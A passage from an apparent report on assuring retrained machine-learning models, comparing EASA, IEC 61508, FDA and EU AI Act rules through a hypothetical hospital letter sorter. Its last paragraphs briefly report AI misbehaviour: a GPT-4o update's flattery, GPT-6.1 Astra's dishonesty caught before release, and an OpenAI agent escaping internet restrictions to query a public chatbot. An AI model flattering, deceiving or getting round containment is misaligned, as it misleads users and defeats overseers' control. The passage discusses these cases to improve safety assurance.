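The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. The guidance applies to models that developers train and freeze before approval, and it excludes models that learn in service. EASA began to turn the guidance into formal rules with a proposal in November 2025.

EASA's measures are more detailed than those in the FDA and EU texts. Developers test the frozen model on separate data and estimate how far its performance in service could differ. They check that small changes in the input do not cause large changes in the output. They also check the stability of the learning algorithm, which is how much the resulting model changes when the training data change slightly or training starts from different random parameters. This last measure describes the training procedure, so it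 can remain useful after retraining with the same procedure. It also addresses the problem that D'Amour and colleagues found in models that differed only by chance.

Retraining an approved model is a change to the design. Under EU aviation rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability or other characteristics that affect airworthiness, and major otherwise. Both kinds need approval, although an authorised design company can approve minor changes itself. The same rules apply whether or not the developer foresaw the retraining.

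IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, is stricter about old evidence. Its second edition, from 2010, lets engineers justify a component as "proven in use" by its operating record. The record must be for a specific configuration of the component, and the earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or close enough, with an analysis of any differences. The statistics are based on failure-free demands, provided that the demands are independent, they have the same distribution as those in future use, and somebody would have detected any failure.

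Under IEC 61508, a retrained model is a new configuration, so its predecessor's operating record does not make it proven in use. Engineers have to follow the standard's ordinary procedure for modifications, which starts with an analysis of what the change affects. For a learned model, that analysis can rarely show that any behaviour is unaffected. The conservative Bayesian methods described earlier are an attempt to count the predecessor's record as some evidence for the retrained model, which IEC 61508 does not do.

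The table shows what each set of rules would mean for the letter sorter if it fell under them.

| Rules | Main measures | Monthly retraining, planned from the start | Unforeseen retraining after an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA plan | Tests and pass marks that the manufacturer proposes and the FDA reviews | Release if the version passes | New application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
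| EU AI Act | Stated accuracy, robustness, logs, monitoring | Release if the documentation covers the change | New assessment if compliance or purpose changes |
| EASA | Performance and stability of a frozen model, stability of the learning algorithm | Approval for each version | Approval for the new version |
| IEC 61508, proven in use | Failure-free record of one configuration | Each version needs its own record or another justification | The same |

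### Plans and behaviour that nobody predicted

The main objection to planning changes in advance is that developers can only plan for what they can imagine. For example, none of the release tests for the April 2025 GPT-4o update measured flattery. Lee and colleagues argue that listing every hazard before operation is infeasible for AI, because developers discover new capabilities and risks after training. thezvi similarly worries that OpenAI's guidelines rely on an enumerated list of risks, and doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

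Regulators partly address this by deliberately keeping the plan narrow. Any change it does not list goes back for review, so a manufacturer gains nothing by failing to foresee one. But a planned change can still have unforeseen effects. If the letter sorter's monthly retraining follows the plan and passes every test, the developer may release the new version even if it has become worse at something the plan does not measure, such as sorting letters in a rare dialect. The EU wording may be a little stricter, since it exempts planned changes to "its performance" as well as to the system. An unplanned drop in performance would arguably fall outside that exemption, though the provider would first have to notice it.

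Another reply is to plan the response to problems, since the developer cannot predict what a new version will get wrong. The developer can decide in advance who looks for problems, what pauses the service and how staff restore the old version. OpenAI's dissent reports and pause plans are examples, as is the rollback in the continuous-evolution pattern. This works when somebody notices the problem soon and staff can undo the damage. Anthropic took weeks to detect its first serving bug in 2025, and a hospital cannot undo six weeks' delay for a patient with a spinal emergency. To detect problems sooner, thezvi suggests counting an attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Attempts are more common than successes, so they give developers more data before anybody suffers harm.

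Lee and colleagues propose expecting discoveries and building them into the assurance case. Testers search for failures in conditions like those of real use, explain each one, fix it and add a test for it, so the plan grows with experience. A new behaviour still has to appear once before anyone can test for it. It is encouraging that OpenAI's tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty before release, but OpenAI was already looking for that kind of behaviour.

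Limiting what any version can do is the approach that depends least on prediction. Retraining cannot make the sorter overrule the hospital's symptom rule, so that part of the case needs no new test when the model changes. Limits can have gaps, though. In September 2026 one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI now accepts that it should not rely on isolation alone. Limits also add work. If the symptom rule flags one routine letter in ten, nurses will read about 475 extra letters a month, whether or not the current version of the sorter needs this safeguard.
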